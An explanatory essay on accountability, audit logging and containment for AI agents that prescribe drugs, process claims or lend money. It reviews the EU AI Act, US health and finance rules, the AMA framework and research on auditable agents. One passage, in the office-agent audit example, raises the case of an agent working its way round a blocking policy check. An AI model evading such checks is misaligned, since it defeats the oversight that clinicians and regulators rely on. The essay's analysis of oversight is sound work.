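# Accountability, auditability and risk containment in AI decision-making for healthcare and other regulated sectors

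## What accountability, auditability and containment mean for an AI decision

Accountability, auditability and containment are three conditions for using an AI system in work that law or professional rules govern, such as prescribing drugs, paying insurance claims, lending money or granting benefits. Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation must explain a decision and can face consequences for it. Auditability means that the system keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct and judge a decision. Containment means that limits on what the system can reach, do and damage hold even when its output is wrong. Medicine and bookkeeping worked out versions of all three long before AI. These conditions have become pressing again because developers now build AI agents, systems that act through software tools as well as producing text or scores.

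### From request to effect

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulties. A patient takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and requests a 90-day renewal through her clinic's website. Lisinopril can raise potassium in the blood enough to disturb the heart's rhythm, so prescribers check the level from time to time. An AI agent reads her chart, finds a normal potassium result from three weeks ago, and proposes renewal. A clinician looks at the proposal and approves it. The clinic's software sends the order to the pharmacy, which dispenses the tablets.

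The decision path is that whole sequence, from the request to its effect. It includes the data read, the model's output, the checks, the approval, the action and the result. Much of it lies outside the model. The agent has to open the right patient's chart and pick the right result from several. The clinician's screen has to show the same result that the agent used. The order that leaves the clinic has to match the one the clinician approved, and the pharmacy has to receive it only once. An error at any of these steps can turn a sound recommendation into a bad prescription, though somebody can also catch a bad recommendation before it causes harm.

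In this version the agent advises. If the clinic changes one setting so that the order goes out as soon as some automatic checks pass, the agent acts. The model, the chart and the wording of the recommendation may all be the same as before, but no person with authority has to approve the output before it takes effect. The labels "advises" and "acts" fit individual steps better than whole products, because an agent that only advises on the renewal may still act on its own when it messages the patient to ask about side effects.

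In *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) want healthcare to govern the path an AI system takes as well as the answer it gives, because AI is moving from advice to action. They write for the Electronic Health Record Association, a trade body of health-record software companies, and for the physician committee of HIMSS, the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society. They argue that asking whether the output was correct made sense when it was a draft for a person to weigh. An agent, however, plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes, stops or hands the task to a person. In their example of a colonoscopy referral, a text-generating assistant might draft a scheduling message. An agent could find the eligible patient, verify the paperwork, make contact, offer appointments, book one and send the preparation instructions, and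 no person need be involved unless the agent flags a problem. A reviewer who checked only the final booking would miss most of what could go wrong.

One proposal is that evaluators check whether the agent completed the right workflow, used only permitted actions, followed policy, escalated when it should have, and did so reliably enough. An organisation then has to decide which tools the agent may call, which systems it may write to and what must be true before each action. It also has to be able to reconstruct events afterwards.

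The piece is an opinion by two employees of health software companies, but its core argument follows from how agents work and needs no data. It also claims, less convincingly, that the record itself becomes the means of supervision because an agent's steps run faster than anyone can watch. That is true only if somebody reads the record, and reading it on Thursday does not undo the doses of a drug that a patient started on Tuesday. The piece comes close to the same difficulty when it discusses prior authorisation, the insurer's approval that some treatments need in advance. If a clinic built an agent so that nobody would have to review the submissions, it is unclear who is responsible for a denial that arrives a week later.

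Doctors' organisations are addressing the same questions in the absence of federal regulation, Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted the position that AI should assist, not make decisions autonomously. Kallur summarises the AMA's October framework for agents in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. The framework has clinicians establish what function the AI performs, what evidence supports it, what it may do and under whose oversight, and who is responsible for the outcome. It is not binding, and it is slightly at odds with the June policy because under it AI can earn clinical authority through evidence, and that authority can change as the evidence does.

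### Answering to someone

People use "accountability" loosely, often for anything open or well run. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to tell whether a given official was accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Either can be a person or an organisation, and the forum might be a superior, a court, an audit office or a professional association.

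Some scholars thought that accountability required only reporting and debate, without consequences. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a penalty, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. He chose the milder word "consequences" because an ombudsman, for instance, often cannot punish but still obtains redress for people. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

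Transparency alone does not meet this definition. A clinic that publishes its agent's error rate on its website has been open, but it has not yet had to answer to anyone in particular. The agent does not meet the definition either. It can generate reasons for renewing the lisinopril, but no medical board can suspend its licence and no court can order it to pay damages. Those reasons can at most support an account that someone else gives, whether the clinician who approved the order gives it to the board or the clinic gives it to a court or a regulator. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025), which builds on Bovens, takes a similar view of explainable AI, the family of methods that aim to show why a model produced its output. It treats explainable AI as a tool that helps people justify decisions to one another, but denies that it solves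 the accountability problem alone.

The political scientist Lindberg, who counted well over 100 sub-types and usages of "accountability" in the literature, objects that the vocabulary of actors and forums gives old ideas new names and blurs the line between accountability and other constraints on an actor's power. The vocabulary is still useful for AI decisions, because a hospital that uses it has to name who answers and who asks. But the second half of the objection is serious. A software limit that stops an agent from prescribing opioids constrains it very effectively without anyone giving an account, so it needs a separate name, containment.

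### Evidence and limits

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by computer scientists, distinguishes three things that discussions of AI oversight tend to conflate. It treats accountability as the goal, which is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing means using that evidence to reconstruct what happened. Even excellent auditors cannot audit a system that doesn't provide enough of this evidence.

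The paper's running example is an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Somebody then has to establish what happened, whether it broke policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper argues that nobody could answer these questions with confidence for most deployed agents. It sets out five conditions for a defensible audit, from recovering the agent's actions to protecting the record against alteration.

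The paper's central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". If accountability means reaching a sound verdict on compliance, the claim is close to true by definition. It holds less clearly under Bovens's definition, because consequences can follow even when evidence is missing. A licensing board can, for example, discipline a clinician for keeping no record at all, though it cannot then find out whether the renewal was a reasonable decision. Auditability also does not guarantee accountability, since complete evidence does not create a forum or oblige anyone to appear before it.

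Nian and colleagues also distinguish preventing harm from being able to answer for it, and containment is a form of prevention. In the renewal case, the clinic might let the agent open only the requesting patient's chart and propose only renewals of existing drugs at existing doses. It might also cap the supply at 90 days and configure the ordering software to refuse any order that lacks a clinician's approval. These limits reduce the damage the agent can do when it misreads a potassium result, but they don't make its readings more accurate. The surrounding software has to enforce them, because an instruction in the agent's prompt to "renew only existing drugs" depends on the same model whose mistakes the clinic is guarding against.

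### What regulated work had already built

Clinics that ran on paper also needed accountability, auditability and containment. Only licensed staff could prescribe, and a separately licensed pharmacist reviewed the order. The prescriber owed the patient a duty of care, as a bank owes duties to its depositors. The clinic and the bank both kept records that an inspector could ask to see. Bagave and colleagues describe accountability in conventional healthcare as mature, with several levels of authority above the clinician, and they attribute the new difficulty to models whose workings are hard to inspect.

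Computer scientists turned some of this practice into explicit rules in 1987. David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that research on data security had followed the military's concern with secrecy, while businesses cared at least as much that nobody altered the books improperly. Their paper prompted a workshop that October, and Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, published the proceedings, with a summary of the model. It works like this:

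1. The organisation marks out the data it must be able to trust, such as account balances, and checks that they match the real world.
2. Nobody changes those data directly. Users work through approved programs that take the data from one valid state to another, and each operation completes entirely or has no effect. Double-entry bookkeeping is the model's illustration: every debit has its matching credit.
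3. Each user must prove their identity and may run only specified programs on specified data. Only a security officer can alter these permissions.
4. The organisation separates duties. In purchasing, one person submits the requisition, another issues the purchase order, a third receives the goods and a fourth authorises payment, so a fraud needs accomplices.
5. Anything that comes from outside counts as untrusted until a program has validated it or rejected it.
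6. Every operation writes an entry to an append-only log, to which programs can add but in which they cannot change what is already there.

The permitted transactions and the permissions contain what any user can do. The log makes the system auditable and, because it ties each operation to a proven identity, shows who must answer for it. The summary in Katzke and Ruthberg says the purpose of logging is to assign responsibility and accountability after the fact. The organisers first had commercial data processing in mind, then dropped the word "commercial" so that the model could serve any organisation with the same concern.

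An AI agent naturally takes the user's place in this scheme, even though it is software. The workshop summary treats software as highly predictable and people as not very predictable, so under the model, programs vetted by experts do as much of the work as possible. A language-model agent lacks the predictability expected of software. The clinic would therefore give the agent an identity and a short list of transactions it may run, and would treat its proposal to renew the lisinopril as untrusted input that another program has to validate. The clinician's approval then becomes a separate duty, as payment is in purchasing.

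The model's rules protect the consistency of data, but a prescription can be well formed, authorised and fully logged and still be wrong for the patient. This limit matters more in medicine than in accounting. The first step is also much harder in a clinic. A warehouse can count its stock, but a potassium result that was accurate on the day of the blood test may be misleading three weeks later because the patient has since started using a salt substitute made of potassium chloride.

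### When one goal is met and the others are not

Suppose the clinic has let its agent renew prescriptions without approval, and a software update causes the agent to read old potassium results as current. Over a weekend it renews lisinopril for 300 patients, including some whose potassium has since risen to dangerous levels. The log records every chart opened, every result used and every order sent, so on Monday the clinic can reconstruct the episode within an hour. The medical director is ready to answer for it. But nothing limited how many orders the agent could send before a person reviewed them, and some of the patients have been taking the tablets for two days.

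Limiting what an AI system may do gives little protection against harm from inaction. At another clinic, the agent can only propose actions, and when it finds no recent potassium result, it places the request in a queue for staff. Nobody is in charge of the queue. A patient runs out of tablets, her blood pressure rises and she goes to hospital. The agent stayed within its permissions, and its actions were fully recorded. The clinic's manager says the supplier designed the queue, the supplier says the clinic was supposed to staff it, and no one has a duty to explain the delay to the patient.

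In a third clinic, a written policy names the medical director as responsible for all AI-assisted prescribing. After a patient is harmed, she appears before the board, willing to explain. The chart now shows a high potassium result, but the laboratory has corrected that result since the renewal was approved, and the software did not save the screen the clinician saw when approving it. She cannot establish whether the agent displayed the wrong number or the clinician approved the renewal with the right number on the screen. The board can still discipline her, but neither she nor the board will know what to change before the next renewal.

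## What laws and professional rules demand

The clinic that could not reproduce its approval screen may not have broken any record-keeping law. US health privacy rules require a clinic to log activity in the systems that hold patient data, but let it decide what the log contains. Much of the law on AI decisions similarly requires a log or a human overseer but lets the organisation judge what is good enough. The European Union has written rules specifically for AI, but most of the relevant ones do not apply yet. The United States relies mainly on older rules about records, medical devices and banks, which fit AI agents unevenly.

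### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, including credit scoring, decisions on public benefits and the triage of emergency patients. An AI system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that requires third-party assessment under a product-safety law listed in Annex I, such as the EU's medical device law.

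The duties fall on providers, which develop and supply AI systems, and on deployers, such as hospitals, which use them. EU device law generally requires outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions. A company selling the lisinopril renewal agent in Europe would therefore probably be the provider of a high-risk system, but a company whose agent only books appointments probably would not.

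Under Article 12, a provider must build a high-risk system so that it automatically records events throughout its life. These events must be relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Logs for those systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for a prescribing agent, so its provider could argue that a log of times and recommendations is enough, even if it doesn't show which potassium result the agent used.

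Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the model's log while the hospital holds the list of charts the agent opened. Neither then has a full record of how the decision was made, so their contract has to specify who can combine the two records. Six months is also short for medicine, where a patient may complain a year after the event.

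Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. But neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case, or requires the deployer to measure how many errors its overseers catch.

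Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider must normally report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The provider must also investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that updates its agent every week therefore needs to be able to preserve the exact version that was running when the harm occurred. For medical devices, the Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, since device law has its own system for reporting injuries and malfunctions.

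Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A person refused a public healthcare benefit could rely on this right. It does not extend to systems that are high-risk only through product law, so a patient generally could not use it if an AI agent regulated as a medical device turned down their renewal request.

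### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed most of this. The rules in Chapter III of the Act, which include Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment bodies the Act depends on.

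It is less clear whether Articles 73 and 86 apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the deferral is limited to Chapter III, and these two articles are in a later chapter. On that reading, they have applied since 2 August 2026. However, both cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" are in the deferred chapter. The two duties are therefore probably in force but cover no systems until the definition applies. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), an entry in a tracker of digital rules, is consistent with this reading, since it lists the monitoring of high-risk systems as subject to a grace period.

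Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore install a diagnostic system in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 12's logging requirements, so buyers who want the logs will have to ask for them.

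The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A of Annex I, where the AI Act applies alongside device law, but moved machinery to Section B, where the AI requirements will come through machinery law. To remove duplication, it also requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where device law and similar product laws already protect people at least as well as particular requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Commission can then limit those requirements. These articles include the provider's duties on logs and oversight design, but a hospital's own duties fall under Article 26 and would remain even if the Commission limited the manufacturer's.

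### US rules for health data and medical software

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds health plans, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. Its technical standards, in 45 CFR 164.312, require these organisations to let only authorised people and software programs access electronic patient data, and to give each user a unique identifier. They must also have a mechanism that records and examines activity in systems containing this data.

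The access rule covers AI agents because it mentions software programs, although it long predates such agents. The clinic should give its renewal agent its own identity, because if the agent works under a clinician's login, the log will list her as opening 300 charts over a weekend when she was at home. But the rule protects data, so an agent with proper access to a chart can misread it without breaking any of these standards. The audit standard also does not specify which events to record or in how much detail.

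21 CFR Part 11 is stricter. It applies to electronic records that companies keep under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example in drug manufacturing and clinical trials, and so it does not cover most of a clinic's ordinary charts. Organisations subject to it must do the following:

- keep a computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of entries that create, change or delete a record, without hiding what was there before
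- use system checks, where appropriate, to enforce the permitted order of steps
- check that a person has authority before letting them sign or alter a record
- show with each electronic signature who signed, when, and what the signature meant, such as review or approval
- hold individuals accountable, under written policies, for actions taken under their signatures.

Together, these requirements come close to specifying a decision record, the stored evidence of one decision path. The check on the sequence of steps also helps contain risk, because software can use it to refuse an order that no clinician has approved. But Part 11 assumes a human operator. An agent in a clinical trial might draft a report of a side effect, but a signature under Part 11 belongs to an individual. The trial's sponsor has to decide which person signs and separately record what the agent contributed, because a signature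 doesn't show whether the signer read the report closely.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from FDA regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. To meet the review condition, the renewal agent would have to show the potassium result, its date and the guideline behind the proposal. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the law but is not binding.

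The exemption encourages software to show the basis for its recommendations, which helps auditability. It also replaces the FDA's scrutiny with the clinician's, which is a poor substitute if the clinician approves everything within seconds. If the clinic lets the agent send orders without approval, no professional reviews the basis for them, and the argument for the exemption largely fails.

A separate 2024 federal rule covers decision support in health-record software. Developers seeking federal certification must give users information about the predictive tools they supply, such as their intended use, the data behind them and how they were tested. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements. Hospitals that want the information would do well to require it in their contracts, whether or not the rule changes. Even a complete description covers only the tool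 in general. A clinician could learn from it that nobody tested the model on patients with kidney disease, but not which potassium result the agent used in a particular decision.

On 13 November 2026 the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which run the large public insurance programmes, published a roadmap for AI in medicine, which the administration calls "clinical super intelligence". The National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) describes the document as aspirational and non-binding. CMS would like a national standard to replace state-by-state regulation, which now includes experiments such as Utah's waiver of prescribing rules. It also plans to work with the FDA on a faster, competency-based route to market for AI-enabled devices.

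The roadmap's test for clinical AI is whether it is "better than today", and it emphasizes monitoring after release. The National Law Review infers that CMS may support early adoption even where some risks remain. Comparing AI with current care is reasonable because current care also harms people, for instance when a renewal request sits unread. But if regulators allow systems in earlier and rely on monitoring, they need better records from each clinic, because more errors will first appear in patients.

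### Finance

Financial regulators have long treated record-keeping as part of the regulated activity. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or themselves, to keep specified records for fixed periods, often three or six years. These records include communications about the firm's business. If an AI agent emails a client about a trade, the firm should assume it must keep the email as it would an employee's. It is much less clear whether the rule also covers the agent's intermediate steps, such as the searches it ran before writing, and an investigator might need those more than the email. Rule 17a-4 preserves evidence, while limits on trading come from other rules, such as the SEC's market access rule.

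Banks also have guidance on models, the statistical tools they use to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced the main text, a 2011 letter called SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes how a bank should test a model before use, compare the model's predictions with what later happened, keep an inventory of its models and document how it manages them. Models bought from vendors still need validation.

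The most useful idea for AI oversight is "effective challenge", which means critical review of a model by people with enough expertise to judge it, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. This describes an adequate reviewer better than anything in the AI Act, and a hospital could adopt it. A junior clinician who understands the renewal agent but cannot get its settings changed would lack the necessary standing.

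The guidance has two large limits. First, it sets no enforceable standards. The regulators write that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it, although they may act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. Second, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to use their existing risk management to choose controls for such systems.

In practice, the guidance can cover only part of the process behind a single decision. Suppose a bank uses a conventional statistical model to score loan applicants, and an agent to collect their documents and enter their income. The guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent. If the agent enters a monthly income as an annual one, the bank may refuse a good borrower even though the scoring model works as validated.

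### Guidance from the medical profession

The American Medical Association's October 2026 framework addresses AI agents directly, which the banking regulators did not do. Its four questions cover function, evidence, authority and accountability. Under the framework, according to Kallur, clinicians should identify the patient population and setting as well as the task, and the review should be more rigorous when the consequences of failure are more serious.

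The framework answers the fourth question most fully. It assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks, and ability to prevent or reduce harm. In the case of the clinic whose agent put requests into a queue that nobody read, most of the responsibility would fall on the clinic, because it controlled its staffing and could have prevented the delay. The supplier would share responsibility if it knew that other customers had left the same queue unattended and did not warn the clinic. The test does not settle who pays compensation, which is a matter for the courts and for bodies of law such as product liability. It is also easier to apply after an incident than before one, so a clinic should still name someone to watch the queue.

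At its June meeting, the association also adopted policies on insurers. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the AMA opposes using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a physician's review of coverage decisions. It wants health plans to disclose what evidence their tools rely on and whether a qualified physician reviewed the decision. It will also press for audits of AI tools used in clinical review, both yearly and after significant changes to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. This audit demand is more precise than most of the binding law, and auditing after changes could catch a faulty software update that a yearly audit alone might miss for eleven months.

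Much of this has yet to be turned into usable standards. The AMA plans to develop them with specialty societies, regulators and developers, covering matters such as how a tool attributes its evidence and how it is validated. A clinic can ignore these standards without penalty until an insurer, a hospital or a legislature adopts them.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they must record, prevent or explain | Status in December 2026 |
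|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Providers of high-risk AI | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III uses) or 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk AI | Competent overseers, monitoring, logs kept for at least six months | Same dates |
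| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI | Reports of serious incidents, normally within 15 days; no changes that spoil the investigation | Outside the deferred chapter, but depends on its definition of high risk |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployers of Annex III systems | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | As for Article 73 |
| HIPAA Security Rule, 45 CFR 164.312 | Health plans, most healthcare providers, their contractors | Access only for authorised people and programs; a record of system activity that someone examines | In force; does not mention AI agents |
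| 21 CFR Part 11 | Organisations keeping electronic records under FDA rules | Time-stamped audit trails, enforced order of steps, attributable signatures | In force; assumes human operators |
| Decision-support exemption in US device law | Developers who want to stay outside device regulation | Grounds that a clinician can review independently | In force; the FDA's guidance on it is non-binding |
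| Transparency rule for certified health records | Developers of certified software | Information about predictive tools | Adopted in 2024; removal proposed in December 2025 |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Broker-dealers | Specified business records, kept for fixed periods | In force; does not mention AI agents |
| US model-risk guidance | Nobody; written mainly for large banks | Validation, monitoring, inventory, documentation | Not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI |
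| AMA framework for agentic AI | Nobody; written for clinicians | Function, evidence, authority and accountability for each agent | Voluntary |

A clinic that followed only the binding US rules in the table would give the agent its own identity, restrict its access and keep some kind of activity log. Those rules would not require the clinic to save the approval screen or limit how many renewals the agent can send in a weekend.

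### Does compliance produce accountability?

Companies often present compliance with rules like these as proof that someone is accountable, and the claim has some basis. Once Article 12 applies, a company with no logs would plainly breach it. A regulator can enforce a legal duty to keep records even when it cannot prove that a particular decision was wrong. Part 11 also ties actions to named people.

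But an organisation can meet most of these duties and still be unable to account for a decision. It might log every event but omit a fact that an investigator needs. It might appoint a trained overseer with the authority to override the system, but give her 400 cases a day, which leaves her no time to work out whether she should. A regulator could argue that this breaches the AI Act's requirement to support overseers, but would have to do so case by case because the law sets no caseload limit.

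Many of the rules also produce records without creating the forum that accountability in Bovens's sense requires. Articles 73 and 86 come closest, because Article 73 involves an authority and Article 86 lets the affected person ask for an explanation. Under the HIPAA audit standard, by contrast, a clinic can have a complete log that no outsider ever reads, and a patient harmed by a bad renewal may never learn that the log exists.

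There is a serious case against laws that specify the log and the overseer in detail, and the history of financial and drug records supports it. From 1997 the SEC let broker-dealers keep electronic records only in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Ordinary business systems don't work that way, so many firms maintained a second archive just to comply. The SEC didn't add an alternative until 2022. Similarly, the FDA narrowed its interpretation of Part 11 in 2003, after complaints that the rule raised costs and discouraged new technology without much benefit to public health. It also said it would use discretion in enforcing several requirements, including the one on audit trails.

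AI agents change faster than archives do, so a log format that suits today's agents may suit the next generation badly. The European Union accepted a version of this argument in the Omnibus, when lawmakers dropped a planned binding template for monitoring AI systems after sale so that providers could fit the monitoring to their own organisation. They told the Commission to publish a voluntary template instead, by 2 September 2027.

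Vague rules also cause problems, as happened with the AI Act. Lawmakers wrote general duties and left the detail to technical standards. The standards came late, companies did not know how to comply, and lawmakers then postponed the duties by 12 to 16 months.

The SEC's 2022 amendment suggests a compromise between the two. It lets a firm use ordinary storage if the system records each change and deletion, when it was made and by whom, so that the original record can be re-created. The rule sets a result that an examiner can test and lets the firm choose the technology. A health regulator could similarly pick ten AI-assisted prescriptions from the past year and require the clinic to produce, for each one, the data the agent used, the recommendation it made and the screen the clinician approved. The clinic in the lisinopril case would have failed this test because it could not produce the screen,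 and it would have found out before a patient was harmed.

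## Recording what happened and protecting the record

A clinic that has to reproduce an AI-assisted prescription relies on its decision record. The record can fail because it lacks a fact the regulator asks about, or because someone could have changed the record since the decision. Choosing the right fields in advance prevents most gaps. Guarding against later changes requires cryptography and someone outside the clinic to hold part of the evidence.

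### Five conditions for a defensible audit

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the chain of people and components responsible, and σ is whatever protects the evidence against alteration. Each part of the verdict depends on its own condition, and each condition has a main metric.

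Action recoverability means that an auditor can reconstruct the actions that matter to the policy, such as opening a chart or sending an order. The main metric is the action coverage rate, the share of those actions that appear in the record. If a renewal involves six such actions and the log contains five, the rate is 5/6, or about 83%. A companion metric, record fidelity, measures how complete the logged entries are. For each logged action, the auditor divides the number of necessary fields in the log by the number needed, then averages the results. A log that lists every database query but omits what the agent asked for and what came back has full coverage and very low fidelity.

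Lifecycle coverage is measured by the share of a run's phases that an auditor can identify from the record. These phases include retries, approvals and handovers between agents. In one version of the paper's office-agent example, a policy check blocks the first draft of the email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second draft. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy throughout or succeeded in getting round it.

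Nian and colleagues acknowledge that when no approval phase appears, this metric can't show whether nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Logging the start of each step helps. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes an audit trail for agents that writes one entry before an action and another after it finishes or fails, and links both to the request that triggered them. If only the first entry exists, an investigator can tell that the step began and something interrupted it.

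Policy checkability is the share of structural policies for which a test returns "comply" or "violate" rather than "undecidable". Structural policies are rules that a program can test against the record, such as "no order leaves without a clinician's approval". The metric does not cover judgements such as whether the dose suited the patient, so a clinic could score 100% and still know little about the quality of its prescribing.

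Responsibility attribution requires a chain from the component that carried out an action back to whoever initiated it. For a renewal order, the chain might run from the ordering software to the agent, then to the clinician who approved the order and the patient who asked for it. The metric, attribution completeness, counts an action only if an auditor can recover the whole chain. If the log includes the software and the agent but not the clinician, the order counts as zero.

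The other four conditions depend on evidence integrity, because a complete record is of little use if someone has secretly edited it. Nian and colleagues grade integrity from 0, for a log that allows undetected changes, to 3, for a log with digital signatures.

A system counts as auditable when every main metric, the record fidelity and the total length of the missing phases all meet thresholds that the organisation has set. The paper gives no guidance on where to set these thresholds, and Nian and colleagues have not measured all five conditions on a single running system. To calculate coverage, an auditor must know what really happened, and the log alone doesn't establish that. A clinic could measure coverage in a rehearsal, where staff script the agent's tasks and then compare the log with the script.

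### The fields of one renewal

For the lisinopril renewal, a usable record might contain the following.

| Field | Example | What an auditor can establish with it |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | R-5521, repeated in every entry | Which entries belong to this renewal |
| Time of each step | 09:14 to 09:17 | The order of events |
| Requester | The patient, through the website | Who started the process |
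| Agent's identity and principal | Renewal agent, acting for the clinic | Which program acted, and for whom |
| Versions | Model, instructions, settings | What was running that day |
| Data read | Potassium result, version 1, 4.4 mmol/L | The facts behind the proposal |
| Proposal | P-2: lisinopril 20 mg, 90 days | What the agent recommended |
| Automatic checks | Existing drug: passed; same dose: passed | Which limits the software applied |
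| Approval screen | Stored copy | What the clinician could see |
| Approval identifier | A-907, created for P-2 and copied into the order | Whether a clinician approved this particular order |
| Order and result | O-311 sent, pharmacy accepted | What took effect |

The clinic could add the agent's stated reason, though that may not be the true one.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) suggest about a dozen core fields for every event, including the time, the actor, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. They also treat human decisions as events. The record of an approval, or of a waiver of a normal safeguard, includes who made the decision, the reason, the scope, any conditions and the supporting documents. Their trail mainly follows a model through training, release and updates,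 so it shows which version was live and who authorised it. As Nian and colleagues point out, it has no event types for an agent's tool calls, retries or handovers. A clinic needs a record of these as well as of the model's history.

The approval field must also allow more than yes or no. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a governance framework for agents in which a reviewer can approve, modify or deny an action, and the system logs the choice. If a clinician cuts the supply from 90 days to 30 and the system logs only "approved", the record omits the most informative thing she did.

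Suppose the log had no approval identifier and the agent had made two proposals for this patient: P-1 at 09:14 for the old dose of 10 mg, and P-2 at 09:15 for the current dose of 20 mg. The log shows that a clinician approved something for the patient at 09:16, and that an order for 20 mg went out at 09:17. The auditor can still see who gave the approval, what the agent read and what the pharmacy received, but she cannot tell whether the clinician approved the 20 mg order. She therefore cannot determine whether the order complied with the policy "no order leaves without a clinician's approval of that order".

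Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. Suppose that a policy π requires a set of fields, F. The record can decide π only if the entries about the relevant steps together preserve every field in F, so π is undecidable if any one field is missing from all of them. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is a useful warning to anyone buying logging software by volume. Logging another million events would not help the clinic unless one of them tied the approval to the order.

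Sometimes an auditor can infer a missing field. If P-2 had appeared only after the approval, the times alone would have shown that the clinician approved something else. The proposition leaves out such inferences because it treats each policy's required fields as fixed. A clinic shouldn't rely on the times happening to fill a gap. A simple way to find gaps before the agent goes live is to write down each rule, list the fields needed to check it, and look for them in a real log.

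### Holding the fields in existing standards

Much of this fits into formats that health software already supports. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, defines a separate type of record, called a resource, for each kind of information. An AuditEvent resource records, for security purposes, what happened and when, which people, programs and data were involved, and whether the action succeeded. A Provenance resource describes where an item came from, including its sources, the activity that produced it, the people and software involved, and whom they acted for.

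When the renewal agent opens the chart, the software would write an AuditEvent that lists the agent as a participant and the potassium result as the data. When the clinician approves P-2, the software would write a Provenance resource about the proposal, with her as a participant and the stored screen as a source. That resource's identifier can then serve as the approval identifier. The order would also get a Provenance resource, which lists the proposal and the approval among its sources. The model's version can go in the Device resource that describes the agent.

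FHIR references can also point to a particular version of a result. In the medical director's case, where the laboratory corrected a potassium value after the approval, an ordinary reference would lead to the corrected number. A reference to version 1 would lead to the number the agent read, if the server keeps old versions.

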